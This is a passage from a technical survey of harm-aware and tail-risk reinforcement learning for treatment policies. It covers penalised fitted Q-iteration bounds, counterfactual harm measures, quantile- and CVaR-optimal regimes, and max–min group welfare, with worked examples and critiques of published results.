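| 1 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 7.40 | 11.40 |
| 3 | 13.55 | 12.26 | 16.26 |
| 4 | 17.20 | 16.63 | 20.63 |
| 5 | 20.48 | 20.57 | 24.57 |
| Limit | 55.40 | 56.00 | 60.00 |

If the algorithm stops after four rounds, the policy prescribes medication. From the fifth round on, it prescribes surgery, which is the better choice even after the penalty. Because the method changes only the outcomes in the records, the analyst can replace fitted Q-iteration with another algorithm that learns from past data.

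### The bound on the sub-optimality gap

Li, Wu and Shi bound how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest penalised return. They assume that the Q-functions are weighted sums of $d$ features of the state and action, that outcomes lie between $-M$ and $M$, and that the estimated harm rates are off by at most a constant times $\epsilon_n$. With high probability,

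$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{4\epsilon_n\sqrt d}{\lambda_0(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{harm estimation}} + \underbrace{\frac{2CdM\kappa\log n}{(1-\gamma)^3\lambda_0\sqrt n}}_{\text{Q-fitting}} + \underbrace{\frac{2\gamma^K(M+\beta)}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{initialisation}}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and a larger $\kappa$ gives more confidence but a looser bound. The smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, $\lambda_0$, measures how well the records cover the possible situations. If each feature marks one combination of state and action, $\lambda_0$ is the share of records that contain the rarest combination.

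The harm-estimation term accounts for errors in the adjusted outcomes. Poor coverage magnifies these errors, so the term is divided by $\lambda_0$. The errors also build up from round to round, and the final policy can act on them at every step. Each of these two effects contributes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The Q-fitting term comes from noise in the regressions on a finite sample, and it shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. The initialisation term is the error from starting at zero and stopping after $K$ rounds. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $M = \beta = 1$, it falls below 1 after 57 rounds.

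The bound is far too loose to certify a policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $d = 10$, $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and a harm error of $0.01$, the harm-estimation term alone is about 126, but no policy can have an expected return above 10 if outcomes are at most 1. These values favor the bound, since the rarest of ten combinations of state and action can't make up more than a tenth of the records. Bringing the term below 1 would require harm rates accurate to 0.008 percentage points.

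The bound is more useful as a guide to how the gap shrinks with more data. The bound shrinks at the rate of harm estimation or Q-fitting, whichever is slower, and that is usually harm estimation. Under the smoothness conditions that Li, Wu and Shi consider, $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $(\log N/N)^{s/(2s+p)}$, where $p$ is the number of state variables and $s$ measures how smoothly the harm rate varies with them. With $s = 2$, halving $\epsilon_n$ takes about 6 times as many people for one state variable and about 128 times as many for ten.

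This also assumes that the copula and $\rho$ are correct. If the true correlation is 0 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the estimated harm rate in the earlier example stays 8 percentage points too low, no matter how large the sample is.

The penalty weight $\beta$ appears only in the initialisation term, which can't be right. An error in the harm rate changes the adjusted outcome by $\beta$ times that error, but the proof uses the error without the multiplier. The harm-estimation term should therefore be

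$$\frac{4\beta C_0\,\epsilon_n\sqrt d}{\lambda_0(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $C_0$ is the constant in the assumption about estimation error. With $\beta = 5$ and $C_0 = 1$, the 126 becomes 632. With $\beta = 0$ the term vanishes, as it should, because harm estimates then play no part in the policy. The Q-fitting term should also contain $M + \beta$ in place of $M$, since the penalty widens the range of the adjusted outcomes. These corrections leave the rates in $n$ unchanged but make the bound weaker for more cautious decision-makers.

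### How demanding the assumptions are

Li, Wu and Shi call their conditions mild and standard. One of them is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying the update in steps 3 and 4 to any function in the chosen class, without sampling noise, gives another function in the class. This can fail even for simple classes. For example, if Q is a straight line in blood pressure for each of two drugs, the update takes the higher of the two lines at each point, and that curve can have a kink.

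*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) calls completeness "a very hard condition to meet" and considers it unlikely to hold in practice. But Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that without completeness, the data any method needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even with linear Q-functions and good coverage.

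The coverage condition requires records of every relevant kind of action in every relevant kind of state, including actions that doctors avoid for good reason. A weaker condition would require records only of what the best policy does. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that this weaker condition isn't enough for efficient learning in general, even with completeness and a class that contains the true Q-function.

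### Harm close to the optimum's, not below a cap

As in the one-decision problem, a small gap in penalised return leaves room for extra harm. Li, Wu and Shi therefore bound the difference in harm separately, using a *margin condition*. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between the best and second-best action in state $x$, measured by the true Q-function. The condition is

$$\Pr(0 < \Delta(x) < t) \le C_\Delta t^\alpha \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

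so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer close calls. If $\mathcal R_n$ is the bound on the sub-optimality gap, the result is

$$|J_{\mathrm{HR}}(\pi^*) - J_{\mathrm{HR}}(\hat\pi)| \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}(C_\Delta + 1)\big((1-\gamma)\mathcal R_n\big)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The proof splits the learned policy's mistakes into close calls, where $\Delta(x) \le t$, and clear mistakes, where $\Delta(x) > t$. The margin condition limits how often close calls arise. Each clear mistake adds more than $t$ to the total gap, so a policy with a small total gap can't make many of them. Choosing $t$ to balance these two limits gives the exponent in the harm bound. If the gap bound becomes 100 times smaller, the harm bound becomes 10 times smaller with $\alpha = 1$ and about 30 times smaller with $\alpha = 3$.

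Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) used the same kind of condition in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* to prove that the sub-optimality gap itself can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. They argue that some useful margin should usually exist in practice.

The proof of the harm bound has two gaps. First, one mistake can change the harm at all later steps, and mistakes can occur at any step, so the bound's leading factor should be of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 100, but the published bound has 20. Second, the proof leaves out exact ties. In the earlier example with three age bands and $\beta = 3$, treating all the middle-aged and treating none of them have the same penalised value, but one policy harms 6.7% of all patients and the other harms nobody. A learned policy can therefore have no gap in penalised value and still differ greatly in harm.

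Even a corrected bound only keeps harm near that of the penalised optimum, which may itself cause a lot of harm if $\beta$ is small. A decision-maker who wants a cap has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ J_Y(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\mathrm{HR}}(\pi) \le \delta.$$

Li, Wu and Shi prove that $\pi^*$ solves this problem when $\delta$ equals the discounted harm of $\pi^*$. So each penalty weight corresponds to some cap, but the analyst learns which one only after finding the policy. To meet a chosen cap, the analyst would have to repeat the procedure with different weights and estimate the harm each time, much as Wu and colleagues search for the weight in the one-decision problem. Duality theory for constrained problems implies that the best policy may have to assign treatments at random when the cap falls between those that the weights produce.

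With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum of harm rates can be at most 10, so a cap of $\delta = 0.5$ limits the average harm rate to 5%, with early steps counting for more. Because this limits only an average, the harm can still fall on the same few patients every month.

### What the simulations measure

Li, Wu and Shi ran a linear simulation of 1,000 people with 20 decisions each and repeated it 100 times. A person in state $X$ has a mean outcome of $0.3 + 0.4X$ without treatment. Treatment changes the outcome by $-0.6X$ and raises the next state by 0.3. The random noise is the same with and without treatment ($\rho = 1$), so treatment has the same effect on everyone in the same state. It hurts exactly those with $X > 0$.

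The average effect in each state therefore reveals all the harm. The simulation tests whether the method trades an immediate loss against a better next state as intended, but not whether it can handle harm hidden inside a positive average. The results were:

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.30 | 0.126 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.26 | 0.070 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 2.06 | 0.047 |
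| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.71 | 0.043 |
| $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| Random treatment | 1.55 | 0.134 |

A small penalty cut harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Beyond $\beta = 0.5$, harm stopped falling, while the outcome kept dropping and eventually became worse than under random treatment. The paper's main text gives $\beta = 0.5$ for the favourable result, but the supplementary tables list the same numbers under $\beta = 0.1$.

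As printed, the formula for average harm counts the loss that treatment would cause in every state people visit, even where the policy does not treat them. That may be why average harm never reaches zero. In a second, nonlinear simulation, the penalty reduced harm from 0.096 to 0.036 and the outcome from 3.78 to 3.39. Both simulations used a small neural network for the Q-function, so the theorem for linear functions does not cover them. Li, Wu and Shi also applied the method to synthetic HIV records, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.5 and 1.

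### Losses that come back and losses that come late

The method compares the outcome of an action with that of the reference in the same month. In the surgery example, every patient loses 2 points in the month of the operation, which the method records as a harm rate of 100%. Every patient's discounted total is still higher with surgery (57) than with permanent medication (50). A decision-maker with $\beta$ above 7 would withhold the operation even though it leaves every patient better off.

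The opposite error, missing real harm, is more worrying. Suppose untreated patients have an outcome of 5 every month, and a drug raises it to 7 for everyone in the first month. After that, 95% of patients return to 5, but the other 5% have kidney damage from the drug and stay at 2. The discounted total is 52 for patients without damage and 25 for those with it, a mean of 50.65 against 50 without the drug. The harm rate in the first month is zero because everyone gains. In later months, the method compares actions from the state the patient has reached, and no action restores the kidneys, so it again records no harm. No value of $\beta$ would therefore stop the policy from giving the drug, even though one patient in twenty loses half of their total.

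Li, Wu and Shi also allow the reference to be a whole policy $\pi^0$, such as a clinic's existing practice. This doesn't solve the problem, because each comparison still starts from the state that the new policy has produced. The existing practice might never have let the patient get into that state. To count delayed losses, we have to compare whole courses:

$$\Pr\Big\{\sum_t \gamma^t Y_t^{\pi} < \sum_t \gamma^t Y_t^{\pi^0}\Big\},$$

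where $Y_t^\pi$ is the outcome a person would have at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. By this measure, the harm rate is 0 in the surgery example and 5% in the kidney example.

### Replaying the whole future in a simulator

Engineers can make this comparison when they have a simulator. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained driving policies and measured harm against a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible. From each state the vehicle reaches, their method replays the next few steps under the default policy with the same random disturbances, then adds a learned estimate of what would happen later. Harm is how much the worst future violation of a safety limit, such as a collision, under the trained policy exceeds the worst under the default.

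The method thus penalizes a risky turn for the crash that follows several steps later, but it doesn't penalize a vehicle for a crash that braking could not have prevented. An ordinary limit on collisions has trouble with unavoidable crashes, because the penalty weight keeps growing when no policy can satisfy the limit. Vaskov and colleagues deliberately included such cases. The default policy would break the safety limit from half of the starting positions for their simulated rover and 22% of those for a tractor-trailer.

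They compared several constraints, all relative to the default policy:

| Constraint | Rover: caused harm | Rover: reached goal | Tractor-trailer: caused harm | Tractor-trailer: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation over all starts no worse than the default's | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| Average violation no worse in each state | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| No harm, measured by size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
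| No harm, measured by probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

The goal figures cover starts from which the default policy was safe. Two existing methods that don't use a default policy caused harm in 6% and 9% of rover runs and in 18% and 20% of tractor-trailer runs. In the tractor-trailer task, each move from a broad average towards a comparison under the same disturbances reduced harm. The version that penalised the probability of harm did worse in this task, because avoiding all harm required exactly the maximum braking force, and a policy that samples its actions at random rarely chooses that force. In both tasks, one of the two harm constraints gave the lowest harm and the highest success rate.

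The method works because the engineers can rerun the same disturbances with a different driver. It counts only safety violations as harm, not late arrivals. A hospital cannot rerun a patient's last five years, which is partly why Li, Wu and Shi make their comparison monthly.

### Comparing whole courses from records

Without a simulator, the analyst needs assumptions about how the outcomes under two actions are related and, at every step, how the next states are related. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) shows how little the transition probabilities determine these relationships. In one toy example, an observed run moved from state 0 to state 1, and the question is what would have happened at that step from state 1 instead. The ordinary probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 0 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.6, but given the observed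 move, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. A widely used causal model, the Gumbel-max model, gives 0.35 and 0.65, but it is only one of many models that fit the same data.

Uncertainty compounds over time. If the chance that a patient would have stayed well in any given month lies between 0.8 and 1, the chance that they would have stayed well for ten months lies between 0.11 and 1.

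Lally and colleagues narrow the ranges with two assumptions. *Counterfactual stability* means that the observed outcome would have changed to another one only if the alternative action made that other outcome relatively more likely. *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and not observing a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. In the toy example, these assumptions reduce the range from 0–1 to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case total over whatever range remains. They study how one observed course could have gone better, so their method would need adapting to cap the share of people a new policy harms.

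A clinic that only wants to compare two fixed courses of treatment can count each course as a single action, use the discounted total as the outcome, and apply the methods for one decision. It then needs only one assumption about $\rho$, for the totals. But this approach does not scale to learning a policy. With four treatments and 60 monthly decisions, as in the HIV records, there are about $10^{36}$ possible courses, even without letting the choice of treatment depend on how the patient is doing.

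## Protecting the lower tail of outcomes

Every way of counting individual harm requires an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. A decision-maker can avoid that assumption by looking only at people's outcomes under a policy and protecting those with the lowest, even if they would have done no better under the reference. With enough data from a randomised trial, an analyst can estimate the distribution of outcomes under each treatment in each recorded group, and from that work out how any policy performs by this standard.

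### Quantiles and CVaR

The *α-quantile* is the lowest value that at least a share $\alpha$ of people do not exceed:

$$Q_\alpha(Y) = \min\{y : \Pr(Y \le y) \ge \alpha\}.$$

*CVaR* at level $\alpha$ is the average outcome among the worst-off share $\alpha$. Suppose ten people have outcomes of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The 20% quantile is 2 and the CVaR at 20% is $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$. If the lowest outcome dropped from 1 to −50, the quantile would still be 2, but the CVaR would fall to −24.

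CVaR also has a *variational formula*, meaning one that expresses it as the result of a maximisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, z - Y)\big] \Big\}.$$

The expectation is the average amount by which people fall short of a threshold $z$. For the ten people and $\alpha = 20\%$, the formula gives:

| Threshold $z$ | Total shortfall | Average shortfall ÷ 0.2 | Value |
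|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 4 | 1 |

Raising $z$ by one point adds 1 to the formula's value and subtracts the share of people below $z$, divided by $\alpha$. The value therefore stops rising once a share $\alpha$ of people are below $z$, which happens at the $\alpha$-quantile. The formula also works when the tail contains a fraction of a person. At $\alpha = 25\%$, the worst-off two and a half people average $(1 + 2 + 0.5 \times 4)/2.5 = 2$, which is the formula's value at $z = 4$.

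At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the lowest possible outcome. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, the lowest mean that reweighting the population can produce if nobody's weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. So no subgroup that contains at least a fifth of the population can have a mean below CVaR at 20%, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

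When the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, tail criteria do not change which policy is best, because the policy with the highest recovery rate is also best for the lower tail. A nonlinear utility of the outcome does not change it either.

### Policies with the best low quantile

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes*, look for the policy with the highest α-quantile. Their example has one recorded characteristic $X$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Untreated people have a mean outcome of $1 + X$ and a standard deviation of 1. Treated people have a mean of $4 - 4X$ and a standard deviation of $2 + 2X$. Treatment raises the mean only where $X$ is below 0.6, and it makes outcomes less predictable everywhere. Six policies compare as follows:

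| Who gets the treatment | Mean | 25% quantile | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| $X$ up to 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| $X$ up to 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| $X$ up to 0.5 | 2.37 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| $X$ up to 0.6 | 2.40 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| Everybody | 2.00 | −0.02 | −2.29 |

Treating everybody and treating only people with $X$ up to 0.2 give the same mean outcome, but their 10% quantiles differ by 2.6 points. For people with $X$ near 0.6, the mean is about 1.6 with or without treatment, but 31% would end up below −0.03 if treated, compared with only 5% if untreated.

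Wang and colleagues estimate a policy's $\alpha$-quantile from the people in a trial whose assigned treatment matches the policy. The estimate is the value $q$ that minimizes the total *check loss*, in which an outcome's distance from $q$ is multiplied by $\alpha$ if the outcome is above $q$ and by $1 - \alpha$ if it is below. At $\alpha = 0.25$, a shortfall counts three times as much as an excess of the same size, so the total is lowest when a quarter of the people are below $q$. They then search for the policy with the highest estimated quantile among those that treat people whenever a weighted sum of their characteristics is positive. The error in the estimated weights shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many people. The best achievable quantile is easier to estimate, and its error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

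The search can go wrong because the estimated quantile has many local peaks. In one simulated setting, Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025), in *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, found that it missed the best policy 61.5% of the time. They replace it with a series of easier problems. For continuous outcomes, a policy's α-quantile is at least $q$ exactly when at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of people have outcomes above $q$. For a fixed $q$, each person either clears the threshold or does not, and the task is to get as many people over it as possible. The method has four steps:

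1. Choose an interval that contains the best achievable quantile, such as the range of observed outcomes, and set $q$ to its midpoint.
2. Estimate how much treatment changes each person's chance of exceeding $q$. Train a classifier to predict the sign of this change, with a larger penalty for mistakes on large changes. The classifier is the policy for this $q$.
3. Estimate the share of people who would exceed $q$ under that policy. If the share is above $1 - \alpha$, a higher quantile is achievable, so continue with the upper half of the interval. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
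4. Stop when the share is close enough to $1 - \alpha$ or the interval is short enough.

Halving a range of 1,000 points ten times narrows it to about 1 point. The classification problems have no local optima worse than the global one, and the policies can be nonlinear. In favourable cases, the shortfall in the quantile shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/3}$. For counts and other discrete outcomes, many policies can tie for the best quantile. Xia and colleagues break the ties by spreading each value evenly over the interval below it, and prove that every policy that is best for the smoothed quantile is also best for the original.

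In a simulation with 500 people and a nonlinear best policy, the highest possible 25% quantile was 2.25. The new method reached 2.21 and the 2018 method 2.07. *Interactive Q-learning for Quantiles* (Linn, Laber and Stefanski, 2017) describes an older approach that relies on a model of the outcomes. It reached 2.15, and it did best in another simulation where that model was correct. On records of HIV patients, the new method's 25% quantile was 1.3 immune cells per cubic millimetre higher than the older approach's, while results varied by about 12 between random splits of the data.

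### The highest mean above a floor

Maximising a low quantile can cost a lot of average outcome. Fang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, instead maximise the mean while keeping a low quantile above a floor:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_\alpha(Y^\pi) \ge q,$$

where $Y^\pi$ is the outcome under policy $\pi$. With a floor of 0 on the 10% quantile, the best of the six policies in the table is to treat people with $X$ up to 0.5. Compared with the policy with the highest mean, it gives up 0.03 of the mean and raises the quantile from −0.03 to 0.20.

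For continuous outcomes, this floor is equivalent to allowing at most a share $\alpha$ of people to have outcomes below $q$. It therefore limits the expected value of a variable that is 1 for anyone below $q$ and 0 for everyone else. If nothing else restricts the policy, the optimal policy treats a group when its average effect exceeds a penalty weight times the amount by which treatment raises the group's risk of falling below $q$.

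Fang and colleagues instead learn policies that treat a person with probability $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$, where $x$ lists the person's characteristics and $w$ their weights. Because this probability changes smoothly with $w$, they can improve the policy in small steps that raise the estimated mean plus a penalty weight times the quantile's margin over the floor. A one-dimensional search finds the penalty weight. Two of the paper's equations give the penalty the wrong sign, but the one for the algorithm is correct. As the trial size $n$ grows, the learned policy meets the floor, and its mean approaches the best possible within the class at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

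In simulations with two treatment decisions, a floor of 0 on the 10% quantile lowered the mean more when the noise was skewed than when it was normal. With normal noise, the floor raised the quantile from −0.71 to 0.16 and lowered the mean from 3.18 to 3.12. With skewed noise, it raised the quantile from −2.80 to 0.21 and lowered the mean by 10%, from 3.24 to 2.91. Under the strictest floors, the algorithm found no acceptable policy in up to 24% of runs.

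Both research groups also used data from a trial of HIV patients who had already taken the drug AZT and then received another drug, ddI, either alone or with more AZT. The outcome was the count of CD4 immune cells after 96 weeks. Serious infections become more likely when the count falls below 200. The policies used body weight and the initial CD4 count:

| Policy | Mean CD4 count | 25% quantile |
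|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 404 | 219 |
| Highest mean with a floor of 230 | 399 | 232 |
| Highest 25% quantile | 347 | 263 |
| Random assignment, as in the trial | 355 | 237 |

The floor raised the quantile by 13 cells and lowered the mean by 5. But 230 was a low floor, since random assignment had produced a quantile of 237. The comparison is also biased in favor of the learned policies, because the estimates come from the same data that the researchers used to choose the policies.

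Fang and colleagues suggest that a floor on the 5% quantile can ensure that 95% of patients benefit from treatment. This is true only if the outcome measures benefit over the reference. Otherwise, patients can lose a lot relative to the reference and still end up above the floor.

### Why the best policy may need a memory

In a sequence of decisions, the policy with the best CVaR may have to depend on what has already happened, even if the past has no effect on the future. Suppose one patient in ten has a bad first month, with an outcome of 0, and the others have an outcome of 10. After that, all of them are in the same clinical state. In the second month, a steady drug gives everyone 3, while a strong drug gives 0 or 8 with equal probability. The aim is the highest average total among the worst-off 15%:

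| After a bad month | After a good month | Average of the worst-off 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 6.33 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.00 |
| Steady | Strong | 5.33 |
| Strong | Steady | 7.00 |

Patients with a bad first month are among the worst-off 15% whichever drug they get, so only their mean matters, and the strong drug has the higher mean. The rest of the tail consists of patients with a good first month, and the strong drug would give some of them a total of 10 instead of 13. A policy based only on the clinical state has to treat both groups alike, and choosing the drug at random does not help.

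The variational formula suggests what to remember. For a fixed $z$, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below $z$. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the standard method, which adds a running budget to the state. The budget starts at $z$, and each outcome reduces it:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - Y_t.$$

(With discounting, the right-hand side is divided by $\gamma$.) Any positive budget left at the end is the shortfall. The problem then has an ordinary cost at the last step, and a policy that depends only on the state and the budget can be optimal.

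In the example, the best starting budget is 13. After a bad month, the budget is still 13, and the expected shortfall is 10 with the steady drug and $(13 + 5)/2 = 9$ with the strong one. After a good month, the budget is 3, and the expected shortfall is 0 with the steady drug and 1.5 with the strong one. The expected shortfall of the best policy is $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$, and the formula gives $13 - 0.9/0.15 = 7$.

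### How much data a sequential tail requires

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) show that any algorithm learning to improve the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes has, in the worst case, a total sub-optimality gap of at least order $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$. Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average gap is therefore proportional to $1/\alpha$, so learning about the worst 5% takes about 20 times as many episodes as learning about the mean.

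Wang, Kallus and Sun's algorithm matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, under a continuity assumption. Without the assumption, their guarantee is of order $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$, which would mean 400 times as many episodes when $\alpha$ is 5%. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes the assumption for the leading term of the bound. In both of Wang, Kallus and Sun's bounds, $S$ is the number of original states only. Tracking the budget adds computation, but an algorithm does not have to learn how the budget changes, because the change is just subtraction.

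Another option is to apply CVaR at every step, so the policy needs no memory of past outcomes. The value of an action is then the immediate outcome plus $\gamma$ times the CVaR of the next state's value. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that a learner with a simulator needs at most about $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Their lower bound grows only as $1/\alpha$ as the tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks, so the true growth rate is still open.

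This version can be extremely pessimistic. If one patient in ten relapses each month, applying CVaR at 10% every month values a treatment as if the patient relapsed every month, although the probability of that happening for a whole year is one in a trillion. In the two-month example, the same approach at 15% prescribes the steady drug for everyone.

### The people who lose most

CVaR can also protect people from losses if we apply it to individual effects. Kallus calls this *treatment effect risk*, the average effect among the share $\alpha$ of people whom a change hurts most. In the five-person example, E is the most-hurt fifth, with an effect of −2, even though the lowest outcome rises. Kallus argues that comparing outcome distributions suits a policymaker choosing between lotteries, but that a concern for equity should focus on individuals.

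This measure brings back the problem of unseen outcomes. In Kallus's normal model, with a mean gain of 0.5, the average effect among the most-hurt tenth is 0.5 if a person's two potential outcomes are perfectly correlated, about −0.3 if the correlation is 0.9, and about −2 if it is zero. For recovery, with average effect $\bar\tau$ and harm rate HR, Kallus gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\Big\{-1,\ -\frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\alpha},\ 1 - \frac{1 - \bar\tau}{\alpha}\Big\},$$

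although the paper prints the last term with a sign error. In Wu and colleagues' two groups, which a trial cannot tell apart, the CVaR at 20% is −1 where the drug harms a fifth of people and 0 where it harms nobody.

The average effects in recorded groups give an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{individual effects}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\tau(X)).$$

The worst-affected tenth of people must do at least as badly, on average, as any tenth that an analyst can pick out from their records. So a poor estimate of $\tau(x)$ may select the wrong tenth, but it still gives a valid upper bound on the average effect in the worst-affected tenth if the trial is large enough.

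A lower bound requires a limit on how much effects vary within groups. In the earlier example with three groups, the group with the lowest average effect, −1, makes up 30% of the population, so the upper bound at $\alpha = 30\%$ is −1 if everybody is treated. If nobody's effect is more than 2 points below their group's average, the true value is at least −3. Kallus also gives a bound based on the standard deviation of effects within groups. Trial data can limit that standard deviation without any assumption about the correlation, though the resulting bound may be wide.

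Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people and imagined replacing a privately run programme with a public one. The change would raise re-employment within six months by 1.2 percentage points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But Kallus found, at 90% confidence, a group of about 56% of jobseekers for whom the average effect was negative. A group's average can be negative when only some of its members are worse off, so this does not mean that 56% of jobseekers would lose. When the analysis used only four characteristics instead of detailed records, it found no significant risk.

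### When one group's treatment depends on another's outcomes

Liu and Kennedy (2021), in *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes*, object that choosing a policy to maximise a quantile of the whole population's outcomes makes one group's treatment depend on how other groups fare. In their example, a training programme has no effect on people with college degrees. Among people without degrees, 20% gain about 22 in income and 80% lose about 5 if they are trained, while their incomes change by about 0 if they are not. If graduates' incomes rise by about 9, the policy with the highest population median trains the people without degrees. If graduates' incomes fall by about 4 instead, that policy leaves the people without degrees untrained, although the programme's effect on them is the same.

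CVaR has the same property. Suppose a tenth of a population faces the earlier choice between the steady and the strong drug, and everyone else has an outcome of 13 under either choice. The worst-off 15% average 7 with the strong drug and 6.33 with the steady one. If the other nine-tenths move away, the worst-off 15% of those who remain average 0 with the strong drug and 3 with the steady one, so the steady drug becomes the better choice.

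Under CVaR, one group's best treatment can depend on other people's outcomes, because the threshold moves with the population. A defender can reply that this is inevitable because being among the worst-off is a matter of comparison, but a decision-maker can avoid it by fixing the threshold $z$ in advance, like a poverty line. Minimising the expected shortfall below $z$ is then the same as maximising the mean of a concave utility that stops rising at $z$, so each group's best treatment depends only on its own outcomes.

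Liu and Kennedy propose giving each group the treatment with the higher median outcome in that group. In their example, nobody without a degree would get the training. Other groups' outcomes don't affect the choice, but the median reflects little of the worst results. Using a low quantile instead would protect each group's unluckiest members, but it would not give priority to groups that are badly off as a whole.

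### Thin tails and bad luck

Estimates of the lower tail rest on few people. In a trial of 1,000 people split equally between two treatments, about 500 receive the treatment that a given policy would choose, and the bottom 5% of them are 25 people. Searching over many policies also tends to make the estimate for the chosen policy too high, because some policies have good tails in the sample by luck. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations with 500 people, the policy chosen for its 10% quantile had an estimated quantile of 1.75 on average, although no policy in the class had a true quantile above about 1.55. With 1,000 people, the average estimate was still 1.68.

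As with a limit on expected cost, it matters whether anyone could have predicted who would do badly. Suppose that in one hospital, five patients in a hundred have an untreatable disease and an outcome of 0, while the others have 10. In another, all hundred have the same record, and each has a 5% chance of 0 and otherwise gets 10. The average among the worst-off tenth is 5 in both hospitals. In the first, a doctor could identify in advance the patients who will do badly. In the second, all patients have the same prospects and the worst-off are those who turn out to be unlucky, so a policy that gives up average outcome to improve the tail lowers every patient's expected outcome. Some patients would accept that trade to avoid the worst result, but it does not transfer anything from better-off to worse-off people.

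Wang and colleagues describe people in the lower tail as weaker patients. But in their example with the characteristic $X$, about 86% of the people in the bottom tenth under the policy with the highest mean are treated, and their records look the same as those of people who did well on the treatment.

The opposite problem arises when no policy can help anyone in the tail. If a tenth of patients have an outcome of 0 whatever their treatment, and nobody else can do worse, the CVaR at 10% is 0 for every policy and cannot be used to choose treatments for the other nine-tenths. Calculating the CVaR separately for each initial diagnosis would avoid this, but would leave even fewer people in each tail.

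## Protecting the worst-off group

The lower tail often consists of people who had bad luck and whom nobody could have identified beforehand. Another approach protects groups that a decision-maker can name in advance, such as the residents of a district, the patients with a diagnosis, or the stakeholders in a shared system. Members of such a group can object to a policy before it produces any results, because their records alone show that it offers them poor prospects. In the best-known philosophical version, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit its least advantaged members.

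### Max–min and softer welfare functions

Let $J_g(\pi)$ be the expected return of group $g$ under policy $\pi$. The *max–min* policy solves

$$\max_\pi \min_g J_g(\pi).$$

This criterion gives no weight to gains above the minimum. Returns of 4.1 for each of two groups beat returns of 4 and 100. A *welfare function*, which turns the list of group returns into one number, can strike a softer balance between the total and the spread. Two common choices for $n$ groups are the *Nash welfare* and the *generalised Gini*:

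$$W_{\text{Nash}} = \Big(\prod_g J_g\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad W_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i J_{(i)}.$$

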